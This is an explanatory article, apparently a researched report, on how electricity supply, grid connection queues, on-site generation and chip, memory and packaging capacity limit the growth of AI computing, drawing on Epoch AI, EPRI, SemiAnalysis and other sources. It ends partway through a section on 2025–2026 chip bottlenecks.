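# Physical limits on the growth of AI computing: electricity, chips, factories and power from space

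## How compute is counted and what makes something a bottleneck

Artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialized chips, which companies install in data centers by the hundred thousand. These data centers depend on chip factories, power plants, cooling equipment and fast links between chips, and the supply of each can grow only so fast. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has nonetheless grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. How long this growth can continue depends on electricity, chip factories and construction times, and these limits have led some engineers and companies to propose data centers in orbit and even factories on the Moon.

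Compute is the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The totals are so large that people write them in shorthand, where 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros.

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its rated speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 8 bits. At 16 bits, which is more precise, its speed is about half that, so a FLOP figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision. An "H100-equivalent" is any mix of hardware with the same total 8-bit speed as one H100.

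Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. A training run is the one long calculation that produces a model. Developers pass enormous amounts of text and other data through the system and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, after every batch. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run took around 1e26 operations and that a single chatbot answer takes some 100 trillion, so one run takes as much calculation as a trillion answers. Companies' experiments and unreleased models take several times as much compute as the final training run.

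### Two formulas

The size of a training run follows from the hardware and the time:

*training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds*

Chips reach only a share of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. That share is typically 30–40%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI.

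The electricity needs a separate sum:

*power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead*

Overhead covers everything in the building that isn't an accelerator, including ordinary processors, network equipment, cooling and losses in the wiring. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a data center needs about 1,700 watts of capacity for each one, a multiplier of 2.4.

Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, and Epoch AI used it as the starting point of a 2024 study on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, that comes to 27 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of 23,000 US households. The run lasted 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At full speed and 16-bit precision the cluster would have done 1e26 FLOP in that time, and the model took about 4e25, so Meta got 40% of the peak. (EPRI gives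 the run 90 days, which would lower the share to 32%.)

Now scale it up. Epoch AI projected that the largest run of 2030 would be 5,000 times bigger, at 2e29 FLOP. With 2024 hardware and a 72-day schedule it would draw 135 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of the average output of every US power plant in 2023. Three expected changes bring the figure down:

- Chips do more work per watt each year, for a gain of about 4x by 2030.
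- A move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives another 2x.
- Runs last about 3x longer.

Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, from 135 GW to about 5.6 GW. Better chips and lower-precision numbers reduce the energy each operation takes. Running for 216 days instead of 72 lowers the power but uses the same total energy.

Because power is easier to observe than chip counts, companies now quote their compute in gigawatts. A gigawatt of compute is the hardware that draws a billion watts, about as much as a million US homes. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The amount of calculation per gigawatt varies, because newer chips perform more FLOP/s for the same power.

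### The 2024 study of four constraints

Epoch AI worked out what a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need, then asked whether the world could supply it. For each of four constraints, Epoch AI calculated the largest training run that the constraint would permit in 2030.

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
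| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Minimum time for each step of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimate started with the roughly 40 GW of capacity in all US data centers. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts by utilities and analysts, would bring that to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might control a third of it and use 80% of its share for one run, which would then get about 8 GW, spread over several sites. Because every step is uncertain, the table gives a range of 2–45 GW.

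The chip estimate assumed that production would grow by 30–100% a year, with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory seeming likely to limit the pace. In the middle case, 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

Data has the widest range because the compute a training run can use grows with the square of the number of tokens available. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a rule of thumb for efficient training calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so compute comes to about 0.3 × tokens². A 50-fold uncertainty in the supply of data therefore becomes a roughly 2,500-fold uncertainty in the size of the run. The indexed web, at about 500 trillion tokens, would support a run of roughly 8e28 FLOP, and images and video might add enough to go well past that. The estimate left out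 synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training, because the evidence on it was mixed. Latency limits a run because its steps must happen in sequence and each takes a minimum time. In 2024 it was the most distant of the four constraints.

To combine all this, Epoch AI gave every uncertain input a probability distribution, fitted to its own guesses for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It also correlated inputs that ought to move together. For instance, if chip efficiency improves slowly, developers have less reason to stop a run early and wait for new hardware, so Epoch AI linked slow efficiency growth with long runs. For power, it took the lower of what the electricity and the fiber links between sites would allow, then used either that figure or the one for the best single campus, whichever was higher.

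A training run has to fit within all the limits at once, so the tightest one determines how large it can be. Epoch AI estimated that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That matches the existing trend almost exactly, since the largest runs in 2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, and fourfold growth every year for six years gives 2e29. Power was likely to be the first constraint, followed by chip production. Even so, Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and had added capacity on the scale of 100 GW before.

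The study did not assess whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It estimated electricity supply from what utilities already expected to build, making the deliberately cautious assumption that a rush of investment would not change their plans.

### The 2025 forecast and the totals since

A year later EPRI and Epoch AI came at the problem from the side of demand. Their method follows from the two formulas above. Solve the first for the number of chips, substitute it into the second, and the chip count drops out:

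*power = training compute × overhead ÷ (FLOP/s per watt × share of peak speed × seconds)*

If overhead and the share of peak speed hold steady, the growth rate of power equals the growth rate of compute divided by the product of the growth rates of efficiency and duration. With compute growing 4x a year, efficiency 1.4x and duration 1.26x, power should grow 2.27x a year, which is close to the actual rate of 2.2x between 2018 and 2025.

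For the years to 2030, EPRI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2x a year and efficiency by 33–52%, with the higher figure including the switch to 8-bit numbers. It assumed that the duration of training runs would grow by only 10–20% a year, more slowly than in the past. Runs already lasted 100 days or more, and a company that trained for longer than 14 or 15 months would lose to a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms. With duration growing more slowly, more of the growth in compute has to come from running more chips at once. Power therefore grows 2.2–2.9x a year in the forecast, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030.

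The earlier figure of 5.6 GW sits near the bottom of that range. The top of it looks shakier to me than the bottom would suggest, and for a reason that the white paper itself supplies: 

the factors aren't independent. If runs can't get longer, a developer may settle for a smaller run and not build a bigger cluster. Nor does the forecast model supply. It describes what developers would want if the trends held, and EPRI left open whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030 at all.

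A single training run accounts for only part of the industry's demand, because several companies train at once and all of them need capacity for experiments and inference. EPRI assumed that total demand was 10 GW worldwide in 2025, with half in the United States, and projected that it would exceed 100 GW by 2030. Five months later, Epoch AI estimated a much higher 30 GW or so for all the AI chips sold through the end of 2025, which is close to New York State's peak demand. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for overhead.

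The increase from 10 to 30 GW reflects both real growth and a difference in how capacity was counted. The 30 GW figure is the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at the same time, including chips that had left the factory but weren't yet running. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, so the operating chips would need about 24 GW. For mid-2026, Ostrovsky says only "tens of gigawatts."

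Forecasts for 2030 have risen along with the count. The 2024 study estimated that 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States, the 2025 white paper projected more than 50 GW, and Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that US demand could reach 100 GW if the trend continued. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, forecast in 2025 that the US industry would need at least 50 GW as early as 2028. The utilities' plans behind the 2024 figure now look like a poor guide to what AI companies would try to build, though a demand forecast doesn't prove that the power will be available.

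The largest single site in November 2026 was the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed at 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other facility loads add about 20% at Amazon's sites and 40% at many others. If that holds here, Colossus 2 draws more power in total than New Carlisle. The power estimates are also off by more than a factor of 1.4 about a fifth of the time, so a 10% lead is weak evidence that New Carlisle is larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

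The growth is clearer than the ranking. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The biggest project under way, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. That is within the 1–5 GW range that the 2024 study described as possible for a single campus by 2030.

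### Ceilings, delays and prices

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage sets the rate of growth while the other inputs are available. People who argue about bottlenecks often mean different things by "shortage", so it helps to distinguish between a hard limit, a delay and a higher price.

A ceiling is a limit that no amount of money can raise in the period under discussion, such as the speed of light in a glass fiber. Many supposed ceilings apply to only one way of doing the job. For example, a frontier training run might need 10 GW by the end of the decade, and the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, but Ostrovsky expects companies to get around this by linking several data centers.

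When the bottleneck is a delay, buyers can get what they need but have to wait for it. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that new power plants in the United States had recently spent an average of five years in the queue to connect to the grid. The magazine Works in Progress argues that, for data centers, the choice between gas, nuclear and solar matters less than getting electricity to where it is needed.

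A higher price slows growth only if buyers refuse to pay it. The 2024 study estimates that an H100 cost about $30,000, that building a gas plant with carbon capture to supply its 1,700 watts would cost up to $4,000, and that running the plant would cost about $2,000 more. A developer that paid for all its own generation would therefore spend 20% extra. The price of chips per FLOP is falling faster than their energy use per FLOP, which would raise the extra expense to about 40% of the chip's price by 2030. That is a serious expense, but it is unlikely to stop a company already willing to buy the chips.

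Distinguishing delay from price resolves much of the dispute over electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. A December 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. CSIS is mainly concerned with delay, and its central measure is "speed-to-power." Ostrovsky is optimistic about price, because energy costs little compared with hardware, so both can be right.

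These kinds of limit also overlap. A five-year wait is effectively a ceiling for a company that wants to train a model in two years, but it hardly matters to one planning for 2035. Companies can often pay to avoid a wait, for example by installing gas turbines beside a data center when the grid connection is late. Waiting also puts a company behind its competitors, because the industry is growing so fast. If the record site keeps doubling in power every ten months, a project that opens two years late will face competitors about five times as large as it would have faced on time.

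The most direct evidence of a bottleneck would be a count of idle equipment, either finished chips without power or powered halls without chips. The gap between 20 million H100-equivalents sold and 16 million in operation is not such a count, because Epoch AI got the lower number by assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use.

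## Electricity for data centers: grid connections and on-site power

A developer can build a data center in about two years, but connecting it to the grid takes five to seven in much of the United States. Rick Ward, the founder of a satellite-computing startup, gave the two-year figure at a trade event covered in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026). The five-to-seven-year estimate comes from *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), whose authors write for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm sells access to the forecasting models behind its articles, so it profits when readers value its forecasts.

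Developers who can't wait that long either accept a connection that the grid operator may interrupt, or generate their own electricity on the site.

### From application to first power

The developer first applies to the local utility or to the grid operator, which runs the regional network. PJM, the largest grid operator in the country, covers an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. Engineers then carry out a load study, in which they add the new campus to a computer model of the network at its hour of highest demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the next steps. The operator sends an estimate for the necessary upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. If it does, the engineers work out the physical link to the site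 and send a second quote. The utility starts building only after the two sides sign a connection agreement.

The studies and quotes alone can take almost three years. The best figures are for power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. The median for the whole process was 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. That leaves roughly 21 months for construction, though the two medians may cover different projects.

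Because applying costs very little, developers file requests for projects that have no customers yet, or request the same project in several places to compare terms. By October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections in ERCOT's territory, where demand from all customers has never passed 85.9 GW. Across the country, applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for. Many operators now study applications in groups, which reduces the number of repeat studies, and require larger deposits.

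Network upgrades can mean heavier wires on an existing route, new circuit breakers or a new line. The campus also needs a substation, where transformers step down the voltage from the transmission lines and breakers cut the current if something fails. Manufacturers build large transformers to order. The cores are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily, and only a few companies make it.

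In 2020 a transformer arrived less than a year after the order. By June 2024 the wait was two to five years and costs had risen 80%, according to a federal advisory council cited in *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) puts recent deliveries of high-voltage transformers at five years or more. High-voltage circuit breakers took 151 weeks to arrive in late 2023, and one federal power agency reported waits of up to five and a half years for the highest voltages. Utilities also have old equipment to replace. Distribution transformers are the smaller ones closer to customers, and *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026) reports that 55% of those in service are more than 33 years old.

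A developer can save time by ordering transformers during the grid-connection studies, but risks owning expensive equipment for a site that never gets a connection agreement.

A data center's grid power may arrive in stages. When xAI's Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, with the rest to follow once the utility finished its upgrades. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to install equipment for disconnecting them remotely and to cut their use in grid emergencies, according to *Shift or curtail?* (2026).

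Waits vary widely by place. In northern Virginia, the heart of the world's largest data center market, Nishball and colleagues put the practical wait at roughly seven years, and Norris and colleagues mention utilities that report delays of seven to ten years.

### Grids built for a few hours a year

Grid planners have to build for the hour of highest demand each year, typically on a very hot or very cold day, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. In ERCOT's territory, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Planners also assume that a data center will need its full power during that peak hour. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes this assumption to a lack of data on how far data centers can reduce their power use. If they could reduce it during the peak, some grid upgrades would be unnecessary.

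Suppose a region has prepared for a peak of 100 GW, and developers want to add 10 GW of data centers that run around the clock. There is no shortage until everyone else's demand passes 90 GW. If demand exceeds that level for 50 hours a year, by an average of 3 GW, the data centers have to give up 150 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use, or 0.17%. In return, the region doesn't have to build any power plants for them.

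Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how large a constant new load each of 22 grid areas could take before the necessary cuts to that load exceeded a set share of its annual energy. Together, these areas serve 95% of US peak demand.

| Energy given up per year | New load that fits | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

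For scale, 76 GW is 10% of the country's peak demand. In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, the data centers could keep at least half their load running. The calculation does not account for whether transmission lines could carry the extra power or how quickly power plants can start or change their output. The authors call it a first-order estimate and warn against concluding that the country needs no new plants.

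*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tested the idea with a more detailed model, which divides the country into 16 regions and works out, hour by hour, how to run the power plants, the storage and the lines between regions. The study held generation and storage at 2024 levels and priced cuts to data centers at $100,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), so the model would make them only as a last resort. On annual energy, the results nearly match the Duke figures. The grid would fit 125 GW with cuts of 0.9%, and 50 GW with cuts of less than 0.1%.

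With 50 GW of new load, data centers in 14 of the 16 regions would have to shed more than 90% of their demand in the worst hour. In the real-world demonstration that Johnson and colleagues cite, a working AI data center cut its demand by 25% for three hours. So a site on these terms must be able to shut down almost completely or have enough generation and batteries to keep running. If it buys generators, it will have to wait in the queue for equipment it had hoped to do without.

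At this scale, shutting down may cost operators relatively little. In the 50 GW case, no region needs cuts in more than 20 hours a year, and no cut lasts longer than eight hours. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity can support $12–13 billion of revenue a year. Shutting down for all 20 hours would cost about $30 million, whereas waiting another year for a firm connection would cost the full $12 billion. But CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* explains that operators are used to running near full capacity around the clock to earn back their investment. They can pause training more easily than a chatbot, and customers who pay for uninterrupted service may not accept an outage on the hottest day of the year.

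The cuts get worse as more data centers join. At 100 GW they average 146 hours a year, and the longest lasts 43 hours. Location matters at least as much, because the 50 GW figure depends on building where the grid has room, and developers also choose sites for other reasons, including land, water and fiber. Announced projects would add about 13 GW of demand by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, compared with less than 4 GW in the model's allocation. Without new power plants, data centers in that region would face more than 550 hours of cuts a year.

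Regulators are moving toward flexible connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their terms for large customers and to develop services for flexible ones. In PJM, such reforms would let sites of 50 MW or more connect sooner if they agreed to draw less from the grid when supply is short. The operator would send the site a limit on its grid power, which the site could meet by lowering the power caps on its GPUs or starting its own generators. With enough on-site power, it could stay under the limit without slowing any computing job (*Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*, 2026).

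In September 2026 Google, Nvidia, the power-management company Emerald AI and others formed an alliance to promote these arrangements. The members, who would all gain from faster connections, claim that flexibility could make room for roughly 100 GW on the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues consider that figure about twice what their own idealized cases support.

### Generating power on site

When xAI could get only 8 MW from the grid in Memphis, it installed 422 MW of gas turbines beside the data center. On-site power supplied less than 7% of the AI data center capacity added in 2025, but Nishball and colleagues expect it to supply half of the additions by 2028. They estimate that it costs $110–170 per MWh including equipment, depending on the technology, which is comparable to the around $150 that grid power can already cost in major US markets.

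The wait for a gas turbine depends on its size. Buyers of large turbines now commonly wait more than five years, because manufacturers such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have little capacity left for projects that need power before 2030. Smaller, portable turbines are much quicker to get. xAI used them to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, although Horton reports that this route is slowing down as more developers take it. Turbines also need air permits. The price of a plant is less of a problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a plant with carbon capture would cost up to $4,000 per H100 supplied, which works out to about $2.4 million per MW. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, that adds around $28 to each MWh, before fuel. Supplying the gas would require US production to rise by 10–20%, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, which describes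 the increase as technically feasible and the main obstacles as institutional and regulatory.

Gas engines work much like truck engines, and a site can combine dozens of them. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Neither depends on the factories that make large turbines, so both appeal to developers facing a five-year turbine queue. Nishball and colleagues count six or seven separate supply chains for on-site power and think these could together deliver tens of gigawatts a year by 2027. The cost range of $110–170 per MWh covers the whole group.

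Solar panels with batteries need neither gas nor an air permit. Manufacturers can deliver both quickly, but a solar farm produces about a quarter of its rated output on average, so a steady gigawatt takes about 4 GW of panels, plus batteries to last through the night. Today's battery systems typically run down after a few hours. *Offgrid AI*, a white paper by energy specialists, argues that private solar networks could still scale quickly. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, agrees for sites of about 100 MW, but argues that a gigawatt site would need the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid and so would wait just as long. Splitting the site into ten separate 100 MW networks, each with its own panels and batteries, might avoid the need for those transformers, but it would take a great deal of land.

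Nuclear plants run more than 90% of the time, which suits data centers, but they are slow and expensive to build. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia took 15 years and $36.8 billion to build. They have a capacity of about 2.2 GW, so they cost $16–17 million per MW. At 7% interest over 40 years, construction alone costs nearly $160 per MWh, more than five times as much as for the gas plant. Nishball and colleagues expect small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories, to supply perhaps 1–3 GW of on-site power after 2030.

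In one analysis, all the sources of power on Earth fall into four layers, which developers use up roughly in order as demand grows. The costs below include the data center's infrastructure and power supply, but not the chips.

| Layer | Cost per MW | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | $12–15 million | 15.9 GW of spare US grid capacity in 2026 | Studies and upgrades |
| Converted bitcoin mines and land with power | $10–15 million | 8–10 GW in the near term | Few suitable sites |
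| On-site generation | $15–20 million | 26 GW confirmed by the end of 2030 | Turbine queues, air permits |
| New factories for power equipment | Over $20 million | Depends on investment | Transformer steel, copper, skilled labor |

Bitcoin mines are attractive to developers because they already have a substation and a working grid connection. Nishball and colleagues think the price of electricity for AI will rise as developers move to more difficult sources, as happened with oil. Higher oil prices made harder deposits worth drilling, although many people in the 1970s had expected production to reach a geological ceiling.

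### Electricity's share of the cost

Comparing the power bill with the hardware cost shows how much a higher electricity price would matter. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million MWh (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours). At $70 per MWh, that electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or roughly $3 billion over a five-year working life for the chips, compared with an assumed $25.6 billion for the computing hardware.

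| Price per MWh | Electricity over five years | Hardware plus electricity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $3.1 billion | $28.7 billion | – |
| $140 | $6.1 billion | $31.7 billion | 11% |
| $170 | $7.4 billion | $33.0 billion | 15% |

Doubling the price of power therefore raises the total by about a ninth. The starting price of $70 per MWh is low for busy markets, but the total also leaves out the building, staff and interest, and including them would make electricity a smaller share. Nishball and colleagues give fuller costs for a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, which draws 30.5 kilowatts and costs $27,724 a month to own and run. It uses about 22 MWh a month, so an extra $70 per MWh would add $1,560, or 5.6%. Their capital cost figures imply about $33 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, well above the $25.6 billion in the table.

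Opening a data center sooner is worth far more than cheaper power. At $12–13 billion of revenue a year, a gigawatt that opens one month early brings in about $1 billion, though not all of that is profit. Doubling the power price costs $0.6 billion over a whole year. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 MW online six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $2–2.5 million per MW. On-site generation adds about $4 million per MW to the cost of a data center, using the midpoint of each range in the layers table. It pays for itself if the data center opens about a year earlier, and the grid queue is several times longer than that.

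### Can buyers pay their way past the shortage?

This arithmetic is the best argument for the optimistic view in Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Ostrovsky adds that US generation stayed flat for decades because demand was flat, and that electricity prices showed no sign of a supply shortage.

A buyer can pay to move up a manufacturer's queue, but other buyers then wait longer unless manufacturers expand, and manufacturers have reason to be careful. Between 2000 and 2005, developers added more than 200 GW of power plants to US grids, and then demand fell. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed facilities and laid off 10% of its transformer staff, and its chief executive called overcapacity the industry's biggest problem. Horton thinks manufacturers still invest less because they remember that slump, although some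 companies have begun to invest in new factories.

Demand forecasts vary too widely to give transformer makers much guidance. Nishball and colleagues estimate that data centers of all kinds used nearly 340 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.1% of world output. The International Energy Agency expects their consumption to more than double by the end of the decade, according to Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* A doubling would bring it to about 700 TWh. Nishball and colleagues expect AI alone to take just under 5% of world generation by 2030, which would be about 1,500 TWh at the 2024 level of output. For the United States, Johnson and colleagues cite a range of 380–800 TWh. A transformer company that builds for the high forecast could repeat ABB's experience if demand turns out to be low.

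There are already signs of strain. Horton cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that construction had begun on only a third of the 12 GW of data center campuses planned for the year. Nishball and colleagues report that spare capacity on US grids, measured as reliable supply minus peak demand and the reserve operators must keep, fell from 70.2 GW in 2021 to 18.3 GW in 2025. They project a deficit from 2027 that reaches about 40 GW by 2030.

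A deficit of 40 GW is compatible with the studies that found room for 50 GW or more, because the deficit describes the peak hour, when flexible data centers would be switched down. It would affect customers who insist on firm power much more than those who can do without it for 20 hours a year. Nishball and colleagues still don't expect electricity to be the tightest limit over the next few years. Once they include on-site power and converted sites, they find more data center capacity than chips to fill it. Their total outside China rises from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, but that includes sources nobody has yet identified.

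China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar, which deliver much less than their rated capacity, made up 83% of the increase, but the 54 GW of coal and gas alone exceeded everything the United States added. Fortune (2025) reports that China's reserve margin, the capacity it holds beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80–100%, a result of decades of deliberate overbuilding. With that much spare capacity, a country can connect a large data center without first identifying a power plant to supply it. The comparison suggests that the American delays come from rules, incentives and factory capacity rather than a physical limit on how quickly power plants can be built.

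The optimists seem right about the next two or three years, when a developer with enough money can still find turbines, engines or an old bitcoin mine. Finding enough power will be harder in the 2030s. Horton notes that if US AI data centers reach the projected 50 GW in 2030, another five years at the same growth rate would bring the total to 500 GW, more than all the electricity Americans now buy. To supply that growth, manufacturers would have to start expanding years before the orders arrived.

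### Local and state restrictions

Communities can also refuse to host data centers. Ward, the startup founder, thinks data centers are a hard sell because they bring only modest value to the towns that host them, even if they are worth more to the country. His company makes computers for satellites, so he could benefit if computing moved to space, but the local complaints are easy to document. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's turbines after the company installed them. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices in early 2026 were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame poor forecasting by the grid operator instead, and that retail prices rose less than the national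 average in several states with many data centers.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states backed restrictions on data center development, Saxena reports. New York State had placed a moratorium on new data centers that summer, and Prince George's County, Maryland, paused all data center development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on sites above 20 MW, which would cover almost any data center built for AI. Shellenberger's opinion newsletter *Left's War On Cheap Energy And Data Centers Threatens AI Race* cites an estimate that 30–50% of expected capacity may not arrive on schedule.

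Residents worry about their electricity bills when data center developers rely on the grid, but developers who install their own gas turbines face objections about noise and air pollution instead.

State restrictions don't reduce the national supply of turbines or transformers, and a developer can take its project elsewhere. But a load study applies to one point on the network, so a developer that moves has to start again with a new application. The 50 GW estimate for flexible connections also assumes developers can build wherever the grid has room, so restrictions limit what those connections can achieve.

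## Making AI chips: logic, memory and packaging

If Nishball and colleagues are right that chips are now scarcer than power, the growth of AI computing depends on how fast factories can make accelerators. An accelerator needs logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and memory chips, which hold the numbers. Different companies make the two in different factories, and a third kind of production line joins them. Only a few companies can do any of these jobs well enough for AI.

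### From silicon disc to accelerator

Logic chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon 12 inches across. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of circuitry onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than the light in older machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML earned about $4.6 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to around $270 million each.

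Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 5 nanometers (nm) or 3 nm. The names no longer match the size of any part, but a smaller number still means that more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. Its only competitors in those generations are Samsung and Intel. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one. After testing, workers cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, depending on their size and how many have defects.

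High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, the working memory in any computer, with wires running vertically through the stack. It sits next to the logic die, so data travels only millimeters. Many accelerators are moving from stacks of eight chips to stacks of 12. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, another SemiAnalysis article, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect the ratio to approach four as the industry moves to the next version, HBM4.

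Advanced packaging joins the logic to the memory. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, which is then attached to a larger base. TSMC has passed some of this work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor. Intel sells an alternative called EMIB, which Amazon and Google use to varying degrees for their own accelerators. TSMC also makes some chips in Arizona, but it has to send them to Taiwan for packaging, according to *TSMC Risk* in the business newsletter Stratechery. After packaging, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the accelerators on circuit boards and build them into servers.

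A logic wafer takes months to make. Testing and cutting it then take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and more testing take about eight more. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a chip sold today uses a wafer that TSMC finished about 10 weeks ago and memory that the chip's designer bought at least eight weeks ago. These delays are short compared with the years it takes to build a new factory.

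### Packaging in 2025, wafers in 2026

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

The estimate starts with the number of chips each company sold. Epoch AI added the chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, then used die size, the amount of memory and the typical defect rate to work out how much of each component went into them. It compared these totals with the world's supply. It estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer and scaling up to include TSMC's competitors. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis' counts. The weakest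 input is chip sales, which Epoch AI mostly infers from revenue because companies rarely publish unit numbers.

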